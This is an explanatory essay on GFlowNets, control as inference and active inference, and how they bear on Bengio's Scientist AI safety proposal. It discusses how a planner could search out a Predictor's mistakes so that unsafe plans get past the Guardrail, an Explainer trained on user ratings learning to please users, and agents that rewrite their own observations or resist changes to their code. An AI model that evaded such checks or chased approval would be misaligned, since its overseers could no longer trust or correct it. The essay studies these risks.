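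Z · P_F(s₁ | s₀) · P_F(s₂ | s₁) · … · P_F(x | sₙ₋₁) = R(x) · P_B(s₀ | s₁) · P_B(s₁ | s₂) · … · P_B(sₙ₋₁ | x)

Here s₀ is the empty starting state, s₁, s₂, ... are the partly built objects along the path, and x is the object finished after n steps. P_F is the forward policy, the probability that the network moves from one state to the next. P_B is the backward policy, the probability that a path reached a given state from a particular previous state. R(x) is the reward for x. Z is a single number that must satisfy the equation for every path.

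Only one path leads to A, so its backward probability is 1. For B, the designer can give the two paths a backward probability of 0.5 each. With Z = 4, the condition fixes the first move:

- r first: 4 × P_F(r) = 3 × 1, so P_F(r) = 0.75
- p first: 4 × P_F(p) = 1 × 0.5, so P_F(p) = 0.125
- q first: 4 × P_F(q) = 1 × 0.5, so P_F(q) = 0.125

The two routes to B have a combined probability of 25%. If the designer had split the backward probability 90% to 10% instead, the routes would have probabilities of 22.5% and 2.5%, and the sampler would still produce B 25% of the time.

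This works for any set of objects. If we add up the condition over all the paths that end in x, the right-hand side becomes R(x), because the backward probabilities of those paths sum to one. The left-hand side becomes Z times the total probability of producing x. The network therefore produces x with probability R(x)/Z, and Z must equal the sum of all the rewards.

To turn the network into a posterior sampler, let the objects be hypotheses h, let D be the data, and set

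R(h) = P(h) · P(D | h)

Z is then P(D), the denominator in Bayes' rule. In the coin example, the rewards are 0.00336 for "biased" and 0.00049 for "fair", and they sum to 0.00384, so the network samples "biased" 87% of the time. Nobody has to calculate Z, because the network learns it during training.

Training minimizes the squared logarithm of the ratio of the left-hand side to the right-hand side. If the network starts with Z = 1 and picks each fragment with probability 1/3, the path to A has a loss of (ln 1/9)² ≈ 4.83 and each path to B has a loss of (ln 2/3)² ≈ 0.16. Gradient descent raises Z and makes r more likely. *Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced this loss because earlier ones compared neighbouring states, so finding a good object affected the first steps that led to it only after many updates. The new loss corrects every step on a path at once, although long paths can make the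 updates noisier.

### Paths and the entropy bonus

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximizes its expected reward, so it would build A every time. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning also pays the agent for keeping its choices varied. It maximizes

E[ Σ r(step) + α · Σ H(choice) ]

where r is the reward for a step and H is the entropy of the agent's choice at that step, −Σ p ln p over the options. Entropy is zero when the agent always makes the same choice and largest when all options are equally likely. The weight α sets how much variety is worth. The best policy follows each path with a probability proportional to exp(total reward / α).

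Suppose α is 1 and the agent earns ln R(x) for finishing x. Each path then has weight R(x), which is 3 for the path to A and 1 for each path to B, so the agent builds A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. It earns a bonus for varying the order in which it adds p and q, even though the order doesn't affect the finished molecule. The 2021 paper had already identified this bias toward objects with more paths. The bias disappears if every object has the same number of paths, since the extra factor then cancels.

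Adding ln P_B to the reward at each step corrects this. Each path to B then loses ln 2 (about 0.69) of reward, so its weight falls from 1 to 0.5. The three path weights become 3, 0.5 and 0.5.

| Method | Molecule A | Molecule B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 100% | 0% |
| Entropy-regularized, uncorrected | 60% | 40% |
| Entropy-regularized, corrected | 75% | 25% |
| GFlowNet | 75% | 25% |

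### What the equivalence theorems prove

In *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023) proved that GFlowNets and entropy-regularized reinforcement learning can agree even when an object has several construction paths. GFlowNet researchers had concluded that the two methods agreed only when each object has a single path. The theorem assumes a fixed backward policy P_B, an entropy weight of 1 and no discounting of later rewards. The agent receives ln P_B for each construction step and ln R(x) for finishing object x. Its optimal policy is then the same as the GFlowNet's forward policy in every state.

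They also showed what the agent is maximizing:

value of a policy = ln Z − KL(the policy's paths ‖ the target paths)

The target paths are those of the exact sampler, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that the variational coin program minimized. In the example, the exact sampler has a value of ln 4, or 1.386, compared with 1.332 for the policy that builds A 60% of the time and 1.099 for the one that always builds A. Since ln Z is fixed, the agent can increase its value only by bringing its paths closer to the target distribution. If the reward is prior times likelihood, maximizing this value is the same task as approximating the posterior.

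Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, extended the correction. Only its total along a path matters, so a designer can spread the rewards over the steps in any convenient way, including by giving partial credit for unfinished objects. Their theorem also covers other entropy weights if the designer multiplies the correction by α. They also showed that trajectory balance has the same loss, apart from a constant factor, as path consistency learning, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. A second GFlowNet loss, modified detailed balance, corresponds to a version of soft Q-learning when every partly built object also counts as a finished one.

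These proofs require that each step lead to a known next state. A program that joins fragments in memory meets this requirement because its designer writes the rules. Deleu and colleagues found no consensus on how to guarantee correct sampling when steps have random results and several paths lead to the same object.

A third equivalence comes from statistics. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022, cited in later work under the name Malkin) compared GFlowNets with variational methods that generate a sample through a chain of choices. The backward policy divides R(x) among the paths to x, which defines a target distribution over paths. When the network trains on its own samples, the average trajectory balance update to the forward policy points in the same direction as the update that reduces the KL divergence from that target. No separate reward correction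 is needed, because the backward policy has already divided the reward among the paths.

The two methods differ when training uses paths that the current network didn't generate, such as paths from a more random version of it. A variational program then generally has to reweight those samples, which can make its updates very noisy, while trajectory balance can use them as they are. *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) extended the comparison beyond discrete objects and studied when training directly on a divergence works well. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) linked GFlowNets to reinforcement learning without an entropy bonus, through the standard calculation of how much reward a randomly acting agent would collect.

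Tiapkin and colleagues tested the practical value of their theorem by training GFlowNets with Munchausen DQN, an off-the-shelf reinforcement learning algorithm. One task was to assemble molecules that bind to a protein, with about 10¹⁶ possible states and between 100 and 2,000 options at each step. The algorithm matched the target frequencies better than trajectory balance did, and it found more distinct high-scoring molecules than any of the GFlowNet methods it was compared with. In a second task, generating 120-bit strings, it mostly performed similarly to those methods or better.

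Critics who say inference is optimization therefore have a good case here. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) itself describes the method as treating inference as an optimization problem. A trained GFlowNet also does something like planning. The theorem shows that the agent's estimate of future value in each state is the logarithm of the state's "flow", the reward reachable through it. In the molecule example, the flow is 4 at the start and 0.5 after the network picks p. The network picks its first fragment according to what it can still build afterwards, which is a small control problem in Demski's sense. Tiapkin and colleagues suggest combining GFlowNets with the tree search that AlphaZero uses to play board games.

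### Sampling causal graphs and chains of thought

In 2022, Deleu and colleagues used a GFlowNet to infer the structure of Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Under further assumptions, the arrows can represent causes. The GFlowNet starts from a diagram with no arrows, and at each step it either adds one or stops. It cannot add an arrow that would close a loop. It can stop at any step because every diagram along the way is a valid hypothesis. The reward is the prior probability of the final diagram times the probability of the data given that diagram.

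If the data show that smoking and coughing are correlated but not which causes the other, the sampler should draw the arrow in each direction in proportion to that direction's posterior probability.

When Deleu and colleagues returned to this problem in 2024, they used only five variables so that they could compute the exact posterior. Five variables allow 29,281 diagrams without loops, while ten allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. Deleu's team trained each method 20 times and measured how far its results were from the exact posterior. Within each pair of algorithms that their proofs had matched, the two performed very similarly. Soft actor-critic, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm with no GFlowNet counterpart, did significantly worse on average because its training was unstable.

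They also tried a larger task, building evolutionary trees that explain the differences between species using few mutations. The exact distribution was infeasible to compute, so they took 1,000 random trees and measured the correlation between the logarithm of each tree's probability and its reward. A perfect sampler would have a correlation of 1. Across six datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.97 with trajectory balance and never fell below 0.86 with detailed balance, another GFlowNet loss. Both losses have the same ideal solution, but the choice between them can greatly affect how close a real network gets to it.

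Hu and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (2024). A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes between a question and an answer. A language model can easily calculate the probability of a given chain followed by a given answer. Sampling chains that fit a known answer is much harder, because the model writes from left to right and reaches the answer last. Hu and colleagues treated the chain as an unknown to infer, and used a GFlowNet loss to fine-tune the model to write each chain with probability proportional to that of the whole sequence.

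A text built by appending one word at a time has only one construction path, so the path correction vanishes. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning with ln R as the reward and an entropy weight of 1 would then have the same optimal policy with or without the correction. This is also relevant to the divergence penalties developers use when training language models with reinforcement learning.

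### Hypotheses that training never visits

A low training loss doesn't guarantee an accurate sampler. Suppose the network from the molecule example has learned Z = 1 and starts with p half the time and q the other half, never with r. On either path to B, both sides of the trajectory balance condition equal 0.5, so the loss is zero. But the network never builds A, which should make up three quarters of its output. If it trains only on its own samples, the loss is never computed on the path to A, where the condition fails.

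Mathematical guarantees of a GFlowNet's accuracy depend on its largest error on any path. If the logarithm in the loss is within ε of zero on every path, each object's probability is within a factor of e^(2ε) of its target, or 1.22 when ε = 0.1. The bound guarantees nothing for the network that ignores A, because its error on the unvisited path is infinite. Large problems have too many paths to check them all, and *Generative Flow Networks* acknowledges that bounds based on the largest error are often impractical for measuring how close a trained model is to its target.

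The usual remedy is to make some training choices more random. If the network picked its first fragment at random 1% of the time, it would try r about once in 300 attempts and receive a very large correction. Whitammer and colleagues argue that this ability to learn from exploratory samples gives GFlowNets an advantage on posteriors with many separate peaks. With 10¹⁸ diagrams, though, a little randomness may never reach an isolated peak. Deleu and colleagues consider better exploration essential for large applications.

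For Scientist AI, the missing object might be the hypothesis that a drug damages the heart in people with a rare mutation. A Guardrail that relied on the sampler would then underestimate the drug's risk, even though no part of the system had a goal that hiding the risk would serve. This is an ordinary inference error, but it could be serious, and the proofs about ideal samplers do not rule it out.

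### Raising the reward to a power

Chemists often care more about finding the best molecules than about sampling in proportion to reward, so they raise the reward to a power before training. Raised to the fourth power, the rewards of 3 and 1 become 81 and 1, and the network builds A about 98.8% of the time. In the molecule experiments, Tiapkin and colleagues used powers of 4, 8, 10 and 16. With a power of 16, the example network would build B about once in 43 million attempts.

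The effect is more striking when good objects are rare. Suppose one object has a reward of 1,000 and a million others each have a reward of 1. A maximizer would always choose the first object. A GFlowNet would produce it about 0.1% of the time, because the others have far more reward in total. Squaring the rewards raises that to 50%, and cubing them raises it to 99.9%. The theory doesn't specify a point on this scale where sampling becomes maximizing.

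Setting the entropy weight α to 1/4 also, in effect, raises the reward to the fourth power. But Tiapkin and colleagues point out that this distorts the path correction unless the designer rescales the correction too. Without the rescaling, A would come up 99.8% of the time.

Raising the reward to a power other than 1 also makes Bayesian inference inaccurate. If someone raised the coin rewards to the fourth power, the sampler would output "biased" more than 99.9% of the time, when the posterior probability is only 87%. Developers might be tempted to do this because a sampler that concentrates on the leading hypothesis looks more decisive, but its samples would be overconfident. This would violate Bengio's requirement that training aim at the exact posterior, even though the reward would still depend only on the prior and the evidence.

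### The reward has to carry the distinction

The equivalences weaken the argument that GFlowNets are safe because they sample from a distribution instead of maximizing a reward, and also the argument that they are dangerous because they are really reinforcement learning. Both arguments treat the algorithm's name as evidence about what the finished system will pursue.

Suppose a charity uses a GFlowNet to write fundraising letters, and the reward for a letter is the amount it brings in. A letter that raises three times as much money goes out three times as often. The letters remain varied, and the training code could be identical to the causal-graph sampler's. But the charity is selecting letters for their effect on readers. If donors began responding to cheerful stories instead of sad ones, retraining would produce more cheerful letters. The system is therefore goal-directed by the counterfactual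 test from Kenton and colleagues, although, unlike a maximizer, it also sends letters that raise less money.

The causal-graph sampler's reward, by contrast, depends only on a prior and a fixed dataset. If readers began to respond differently to its diagrams, retraining it would still target the same posterior. Its target is epistemic, it searches over beliefs, and nothing in its training selects a diagram for its effect on readers. Both systems are optimal agents in the theorem's technical sense, but only the letter writer has a world-state target.

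The molecule experiments are harder to classify. The reward came from a fixed neural network that predicted how strongly a molecule would bind to a protein, so training involved no feedback from a laboratory. But the network predicts what a molecule would do once made, and the aim is to choose molecules that would bind strongly. That is closer to a world-state target than to an epistemic one, with a forecast used in place of the outcome. The target is also very narrow, since the reward does not favour molecules for how chemists react to the suggestion.

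Bengio's own rule is compatible with this way of drawing the line. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* excludes reinforcement learning whose reward creates a preference about future states of the world, not all reinforcement learning. It also forbids feedback loops in which a model's deployed outputs generate its training updates. A GFlowNet learns from its own samples, but it can do this entirely inside the computer, before anyone sees them. The letter writer would break the rule, but the causal-graph sampler need not. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* claims that probabilistic predictions can make reinforcement learning agents unnecessary for scientific discovery. If a GFlowNet supplied the hypotheses, developers could have trained it with a reinforcement learning algorithm, so the claim would have to be about its reward, not the training algorithm.

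### What would reward the Explainer?

The Explainer, which suggests statements for the Predictor to consider, is the part of Scientist AI most like a GFlowNet. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* compares the Explainer's proposals to chains of thought, but its definition of the Explainer doesn't specify how to score these proposals. Most of the safety question raised by the equivalence theorems depends on how they are scored.

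One option is to reward a statement for how much it would reduce uncertainty about the query. In the migraine example, learning whether C relieves migraine would move the forecast for the planned trial from 29% to either 80% or 10%, reducing its entropy by about 0.23 on average. Learning whether the brochure has a blue cover would presumably not reduce it at all. A GFlowNet with this reward would propose the statement about C and leave out the one about the brochure. The reward would measure only a relation between beliefs.

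Another option is to reward explanations that users rate highly. This would be easy to implement, and many companies already collect such ratings. It would also teach the Explainer to find statements that people like. The 2026 rule against rewarding consequences names the Predictor, but Bengio and colleagues count averages over the Explainer's proposals as part of "the Predictor's answer", so the rule should cover the Explainer too. Otherwise, even a perfectly trained Predictor could give answers shaped by an Explainer that had learned to produce what users like.

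Even a purely epistemic reward has a weakness if the Predictor supplies the scores. Suppose two sound explanations deserve rewards of 3 and 1, and the Predictor mistakenly gives a reward of 4 to an absurd third one. A perfect GFlowNet would propose the absurd explanation half the time, or about 76% of the time if the rewards were raised to the fourth power. A better search finds such mistakes more reliably. Bengio and colleagues expect the training objective to penalize explanations that fail to support their conclusions, because the probabilities would be inconsistent. That should help, provided training includes the questions that reveal the inconsistency.

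The two components also depend on each other during training. The Predictor is trained on the Explainer's proposals, and its probabilities might in turn help to score them. If the Explainer never proposes that a drug could damage the heart, the Predictor may get little training on that risk and keep estimating it poorly. The scores would then not lead the Explainer to start proposing it. This could happen even if neither component has a goal. Developers could break the cycle by adding random proposals or a fixed list of safety questions, and Bengio and colleagues require that training give safety-related queries a minimum weight.

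The 2026 definitions don't require a GFlowNet. The paper cites the 2022 causal-graph sampler as an early implementation, but any model that learns to propose relevant statements could serve as the Explainer. Developers may train the Predictor on any objective that only the exact posterior minimizes, provided the training meets the other conditions. A GFlowNet would be an awkward choice for the Predictor, which has to report a probability, because a GFlowNet produces samples. Developers could drop GFlowNets if they proved too inaccurate at scale, but they would still have to specify a reward or loss for the replacement Explainer.

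## Planning by inference

A GFlowNet can sample from a posterior even when its developers train it with a reinforcement learning algorithm. Conversely, a program that only computes posteriors can choose actions for what they will achieve. It needs a model of what each action leads to, which it uses to infer which action was probably taken, given that the outcome was good. Researchers call this control as inference. It weakens the argument that an AI is safe simply because it only does inference.

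### Conditioning on success

The usual reference is a tutorial by the computer scientist Sergey Levine, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), but the idea is older. Levine names work by Todorov (2008) and Toussaint (2009) among its forerunners, and Attias published *Planning by probabilistic inference* in 2003.

A probabilistic model of a task gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and an action. It describes what would happen, but nothing in it represents what anyone wants. Levine therefore adds a yes-or-no variable to every step, here called "success", and sets its probability by the reward:

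P(success | state, action) = exp(reward)

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rewards have to be zero or negative. This is no real restriction, because a designer can subtract the largest possible reward from all of them without changing the result. The program then treats success at every step as something it has observed, and Bayes' rule gives

P(path | success) ∝ P(path) × exp(total reward along the path)

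P(path) is the probability of a sequence of states and actions under the model alone, usually with every action equally likely. If each action has only one possible result, all feasible paths of a given length start out equally probable, so the path with the most reward becomes the most probable. Levine shows that the policy formed by the actions on these paths maximizes expected reward plus entropy, the objective of entropy-regularized reinforcement learning.

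For long tasks, the program works backwards from the last step. It computes the probability of success for each state and action at that step, then uses those probabilities to compute the ones for the step before, and so on to the start. The logarithms of these probabilities serve the same purpose as estimates of future reward in reinforcement learning. Statisticians use the same kind of backward pass to infer hidden states from a series of measurements, and Levine's version needs no separate procedure for making decisions.

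A robot that carried out the inferred actions would be goal-directed in the sense used here. If someone blocked a corridor and the robot's model was updated to show this, the same calculation would produce a different route to the same place. The goal enters the calculation because the designer stipulated the success that the posterior is conditioned on, which nobody observed, even though the program's target looks epistemic because it is fitting a posterior.

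### A bet that looks better than it is

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 1. Action B gives a reward of either 3 or -10, with equal chance. Before conditioning on success, the two actions are equally likely. The largest reward is 3, so the program subtracts 3 from each reward before taking exponentials.

| Path | Prior probability | Probability of success | Posterior probability |
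|---|---|---|---|
| A, pays 1 | 0.5 | 0.135 | 21% |
| B, pays 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 79% |
| B, loses 10 | 0.25 | 0.000002 | 0.0002% |

The posterior probability of B is about 79%, although B loses 3.5 on average and A always gains 1. An agent that drew its actions from this posterior would lose about 2.5 per round.

The arithmetic is correct. If thousands of people had chosen between these bets, and a clerk had recorded successes with the probabilities in the table, 79% of the recorded successes would have come from people who took B, nearly all of whom had been lucky. The people who lost 10 hardly appear in the records, so the size of their loss has almost no effect on B's share, which would still be 79% if they had lost a million.

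Using this figure to choose an action is a mistake, because conditioning on success treats a winning toss as something the agent can choose along with the action. An agent that picks B still gets an ordinary toss. Levine describes the resulting behaviour as risk-seeking and notes that a small chance of a very high reward can outweigh likely and terrible outcomes.

Making the agent more decisive makes this worse. Lowering the entropy weight α from 1 to 0.5, which in effect doubles every reward, raises the posterior probability of B to 96%.

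### Holding the dynamics fixed

Variational inference shows where the error comes from and how to remove it. An optimizer adjusts a distribution over paths to maximize the expected reward minus a penalty, which is the distribution's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model.

If the optimizer may change any part of the model, it can change the odds of the toss. Assuming that B always wins raises B's average reward from −3.5 to 3. The penalty for treating an even chance as a certainty is only ln 2, or about 0.69, so B scores 2.31 and A scores 1. Weighting the two actions by the exponentials of these scores again gives B 79%.

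Levine's correction forbids the optimizer to change anything except the policy. The toss stays even, B scores −3.5, and its probability falls to 1.1%. With α at 0.5 it falls to about 0.01%, so greater decisiveness now helps. For tasks with several steps, the correction changes how the program values an action:

uncorrected: value = reward + ln E[ exp(value of the next state) ]

corrected: value = reward + E[ value of the next state ]

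The first formula depends mostly on the best possible next outcome, while the second takes an ordinary average over the possible outcomes. They give the same value when each action has only one possible outcome.

Levine finds the correction slightly unsatisfying because it departs from plain inference in a probabilistic model. The corrected program replaces the exact posterior with the closest approximation that leaves the probabilities of chance events unchanged, so someone has to specify which variables the agent controls. When chance matters, then, the exact posterior can be a poor planner, and the better planner is an optimizer working under a constraint that the designer added. This gives some support to Bengio's view that a Bayesian posterior is not by itself an agent's policy, but it doesn't support the idea that inference and planning need different machinery.

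### Preferences written as predictions

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed to explain how brains work. Engineers have since used it to control robots and software agents. An active inference agent usually has no reward function. Its designer writes its goals as a prior probability distribution over the observations it will make, giving the preferred observations the highest probabilities. The agent then looks for actions that make its observations fit this distribution.

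Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, compared the two methods in a common notation. In the active inference version, an agent scores a plan by the negative of its "expected free energy", which comes to

score = E[ ln P_pref(observation) ] + expected information gain

P_pref is the distribution of preferred observations. The first term is high when the plan will probably lead to observations the agent prefers. The second term measures how much the agent's beliefs about the hidden state of the world would change after it saw the result. Levine's method has no such term, so it explores only by making its choices more random.

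In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin, Friston and colleagues (2026) illustrate the method with a small maze. Cheese is equally likely to be in the left or right arm, and the other arm gives a shock. An agent that enters either arm stays there, but it can first visit a third place, where a sign shows which arm holds the cheese.

Suppose the preferences correspond to utilities of 2 for cheese, −2 for a shock and 0 for a sign. The logarithm of each preferred probability is then the utility minus a constant, which can be ignored because it is the same for every observation. Entering an arm without reading the sign has an average utility of 0 and gives the agent no useful information about the maze. Reading the sign also has a utility of 0, but it reveals which of two equally likely mazes the agent is in, which is worth ln 2. The agent therefore reads the sign first. Wilson and colleagues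 let it plan only one step ahead, so it doesn't foresee that the sign will lead it to the cheese.

The score also correctly ranks A above B in the earlier bet. Active inference averages the logarithm of the preferred probability over the outcomes that the agent actually expects, so A scores 1 and B scores −3.5, both minus the same constant. B still scores lower than A after adding ln 2 for what the agent would learn from the toss.

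Wilson and colleagues measure agency using empowerment, which is the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of action could carry about its next observation. At the start of the maze it is 1 bit, because the two arms look alike and the agent has only two distinguishable options. It is 0 in either arm and about 1.58 bits after the agent has read the sign. The increase after reading the sign shows how information gives an agent more control. But their version of empowerment measures what the agent could do regardless of its preferences, so an agent that sought out shocks would get the same scores. That makes it closer to a measure of what Bengio calls affordances than of goal-directedness.

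### Is a preference a kind of belief?

If an agent's goals are prior probabilities, the agent may seem to have no desires, only beliefs about what it will see. Some of the literature describes active inference this way. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) calls preferences "an attribute of an agent's beliefs" and quotes roboticists who say that a robot's prior beliefs replace its cost function.

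Millidge and colleagues think active inference blurs the distinction between modelling the world and pursuing a goal. They describe Levine's method as keeping an unbiased model of the world and adding the goal as a separate variable. Active inference instead builds the goal into the model, which then "preferentially predicts our preferences being fulfilled". They say this contaminates an accurate model, but that it suits theories in which perception and action form one continuous loop.

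Wilson and colleagues take the opposite view. They start from a distinction associated with David Hume, on which a belief is supposed to fit the world and a desire is supposed to make the world fit it. In their model, the agent's beliefs are its posterior over hidden states and its desires are its prior preferences over observations. An agent can therefore represent that it is in one situation while preferring an observation it hasn't yet made, and the gap between the two drives its choice of action.

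Wilson and colleagues seem to have the better argument for their own model. The agent's expectations and preferences are both probabilities, so the notation doesn't separate them, but they respond differently to bad outcomes. An agent that gets a shock every time should come to believe that shocks are likely. If its preference for cheese doesn't change, that preference is working as a desire. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) also separates the two, using one factor for what the agent expects to observe in each state and another for what it prefers to observe.

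The test is harder to apply if the agent learns its preferences from experience. *Active inference* (2019), a comparison with reinforcement learning, allows this. An agent that got used to shocks and came to "prefer" them would revise its preferences much as it revises its beliefs.

Confusing preferences with forecasts would be a serious error for a system like Bengio's Predictor, which has to report probabilities that depend on evidence. It would fail at this if its prior encoded a goal. With the utilities above, the preference distribution makes cheese about 55 times as probable as a shock, but an agent that enters an arm without reading the sign is equally likely to get either. Someone who mistook the preferences for a forecast would be far too confident of finding cheese.

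Removing the reward function doesn't remove the goal either. *Active inference* (2019) concedes that the contrast with reinforcement learning is in one sense false, because a reward function can be read as the logarithm of a prior preference, and vice versa. According to *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), experimenters testing active inference agents in standard reinforcement learning environments commonly treat the environment's reward signal as the observation the agent prefers. The designer still has to specify the agent's preferences, and the same paper notes that the field has largely overlooked how to do this and what difference the choice makes.

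### Asking which plan worked

A predictor can do this kind of planning without a reward variable, because a user can put the goal into the question. If a user asks which plan a company used, given that its project succeeded, an accurate answer will favour plans that lead to success. The user can then carry one out.

The selection can be strong. In an invented example, a thousand firms bid for harbour contracts. Ten of them bribe an official and win half the time, while the honest firms win 1% of the time. A firm picked at random has a 1% chance of being one that bribes, but a firm that won has a 34% chance. If honest firms win only once in 10,000 bids, that chance rises to 98%. Conditioning on a rarer success shifts more of the probability towards whatever can still achieve it. Conditioning on a success that no human firm could achieve might even produce a prediction of what some other AI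 system would do, which raises separate problems.

Without any change to the Predictor, the same answer would help an auditor find firms that pay bribes and help a bidder decide whether to pay one. Like the coin program when the gambler swapped its proportions, an honest Predictor would keep giving 34% however the bidder used the answer, because that use doesn't change what past winners did. (Questions about a bid that the answer itself might influence are less simple.) The Predictor therefore isn't goal-directed toward winning contracts, but the bidder's whole system is.

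The Predictor's target here is still epistemic. Selection for outcomes happens outside it, when someone defines success, a person or program drafts candidate plans, and a rule picks one to carry out.

The phrasing of the question also matters. A question about what successful firms did mixes up how well a plan works with how many firms use it, so an excellent plan that nobody has tried would score close to zero. It also picks up correlations that aren't causal, since firms that pay bribes may have better connections and might have won anyway. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* deals with both problems by allowing questions about interventions, which concern what would happen if somebody took an action, regardless of what had led others to take it.

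Asking about interventions doesn't solve the problem with the bet. Under Levine's definition of success, choosing B leads to success half the time and choosing A only 13.5% of the time, so a question about intervening also favours B. This definition treats a ruinous loss the same as any other failure. To account for the size of the loss, the Scaffold would have to get the probability of each payoff and then calculate the average payoff, which is −3.5 for B. This has the same effect as Levine's correction, and it happens outside the Predictor, in code that people can read. If a user asks only which plan is most likely to succeed, an honest answer may recommend a plan that ends in disaster half the time.

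### Building an agent from the Predictor

Bengio intends to build an agent this way himself. In a podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded before the 2026 paper appeared, he said that the "same kind of math" could be used to construct a policy or an agent. One would ask the Predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose actions based on the answers. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that critics had once objected to the proposal because it made an oracle too easy to turn into an agent. Bengio agreed that he had something like this use of the Predictor in mind, and said he could have presented the idea better, having focused so much on predictors that are not agents.

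He warned that a capable planner will find the Predictor's mistakes. Suppose a program generates a million plans, of which 10,000 are disastrous, and the Predictor recognizes 99.9% of the disastrous ones, so ten get through. A random pick from the plans that passed would be disastrous about once in 99,000 tries. But if those ten also cut corners in ways that make them look unusually likely to succeed, a program that takes the highest-scoring plan may pick one of them every time. Bengio compared this to jailbreaks, in which people find inputs that defeat a model's safety training.

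Bengio offered two remedies. The Predictor could estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system rejects plans in areas where the Predictor is unreliable. Developers could also train the planner and the Guardrail together, as one network that answers different kinds of question, and avoid optimizing the planner too hard where the Guardrail is uncertain. The first remedy depends on error estimates that may be wrong, though he said that his mathematical guarantees don't require those estimates. The second at least avoids training a planner whose reward depends on getting past a fixed Guardrail.

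It is less clear how joint training would fit the rule of consequence-invariance. A network could learn from a fixed dataset to answer "which action was taken, given that the goal was achieved?" just as it learns to answer any other question. Its target would be a posterior, and no deployed answer would feed back into training. Yet if a machine carried out its answers, the network would function as a policy. The rule restricts how training selects a network but doesn't limit what people ask it afterwards. If developers instead rewarded the network for the predicted success of its actions, they would break the rule, which covers predicted consequences as well as real ones.

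Bengio told 80,000 Hours that both the Predictor and the agentic version would have an exponentially small probability of achieving a goal that is harmful and difficult. The 2026 paper argues for this kind of result only for the Predictor. Its abstract notes that the guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor as part of an agentic system, and it leaves safety cases for agentic Scaffolds to future work.

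The missing proof matters because a planner's search could undermine part of the paper's argument, which is that serious harm would need many mistakes that fit together and that training is unlikely to produce such a pattern by accident. Even if the Predictor's errors were scattered at random, a planner that searches through a million plans could pick out the few errors that combine to make an unsafe plan look safe.

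The Guardrail would also have to change. According to the paper, an agent would need a cautious default action if the Predictor can withhold an answer. A program that drafts letters could stop and ask, but stopping suddenly may not be cautious for one driving a lorry down a motorway, so somebody would have to work out its default action in advance.

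## Agents whose only goal is knowledge

The programmer who builds a planner around a predictor chooses the planner's goal. That goal could be knowledge alone, with no reward for making money or pleasing users. If an epistemic goal were enough to make an AI safe, this system should be safe. Theorists have studied such agents since 2011.

### Rewarding an agent for what it learns

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learning agent, starts with a prior over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. It updates the prior by Bayes' rule and takes whichever action has the highest expected reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau objected that a "teacher" has to supply those rewards. His own agent works in much the same way, but its score depends on what it learns. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration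 of such agents, explains that this approach is appealing because knowledge is an objective quantity once the designer has chosen a prior and a set of possible environments.

Orseau first scored the agent on how improbable its observations were. If the world contains no randomness, an improbable observation rules out many of the environments the agent had considered possible, so surprise is a good measure of learning. In a random world, the agent can be surprised without learning anything. A screen of static that shows one of 256 patterns at random gives the agent 8 bits of surprise every time it looks. A yes-or-no experiment gives at most 1 bit on average, so the agent could watch the screen forever instead of doing experiments it would learn from.

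Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solved this by scoring the agent on information gain, the drop in the entropy of its beliefs:

information gain = H(beliefs before the result) − H(beliefs after the result)

The agent has to act before it sees the result, so it uses the average over the results it expects. That average comes to

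expected information gain = Σ w(ν) · KL( ν ‖ ξ ), summed over the environments ν

Here w(ν) is the current probability of environment ν. The divergence compares ν's prediction of the result with ξ, the probability-weighted average of all the environments' predictions. An experiment scores highly when the environments make confident predictions that contradict each other. The static scores zero because every environment makes the same prediction about it.

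Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved that this agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), Leike and Hutter point out that a Bayesian agent that seeks reward generally doesn't learn this. They also prove that an ordinary computer could approach a nearly optimal knowledge-seeking agent through a series of improving guesses, although nobody could tell when the guesses were good enough.

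Small flaws in the score can still make the agent choose uninformative actions. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, a surprise-seeking agent has two actions. The first reveals which of two worlds the agent is in, but gets a response only 10% of the time. The second gets a response half the time and reveals nothing. Unless the designer corrects for worlds that stop responding, the first action scores 0.43 and the second scores 0.5, so the agent picks the second.

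Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested simplified versions of these agents in small mazes, where one tile typically gave a reward of 100 three times out of four. The agent that maximized reward had almost stopped exploring after 150 steps. In one run, the information-seeking agent found the reward tile early, moved on, and had seen more than 90% of the maze by step 440. In an easier setup, the tile's location was the only unknown, so finding it left the agents nothing more to learn. The surprise-seeking agents then stayed on the tile, because its random rewards were the only unpredictable thing left, while the information-seeking agent moved at random.

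### Self-deception and survival

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau compared the 2011 agent with three others. They gave each agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its observations before they reach it. They then made the agents mortal by allowing the environment to change their code.

| Agent | What raises its score | With a delusion box | If the environment can change its code |
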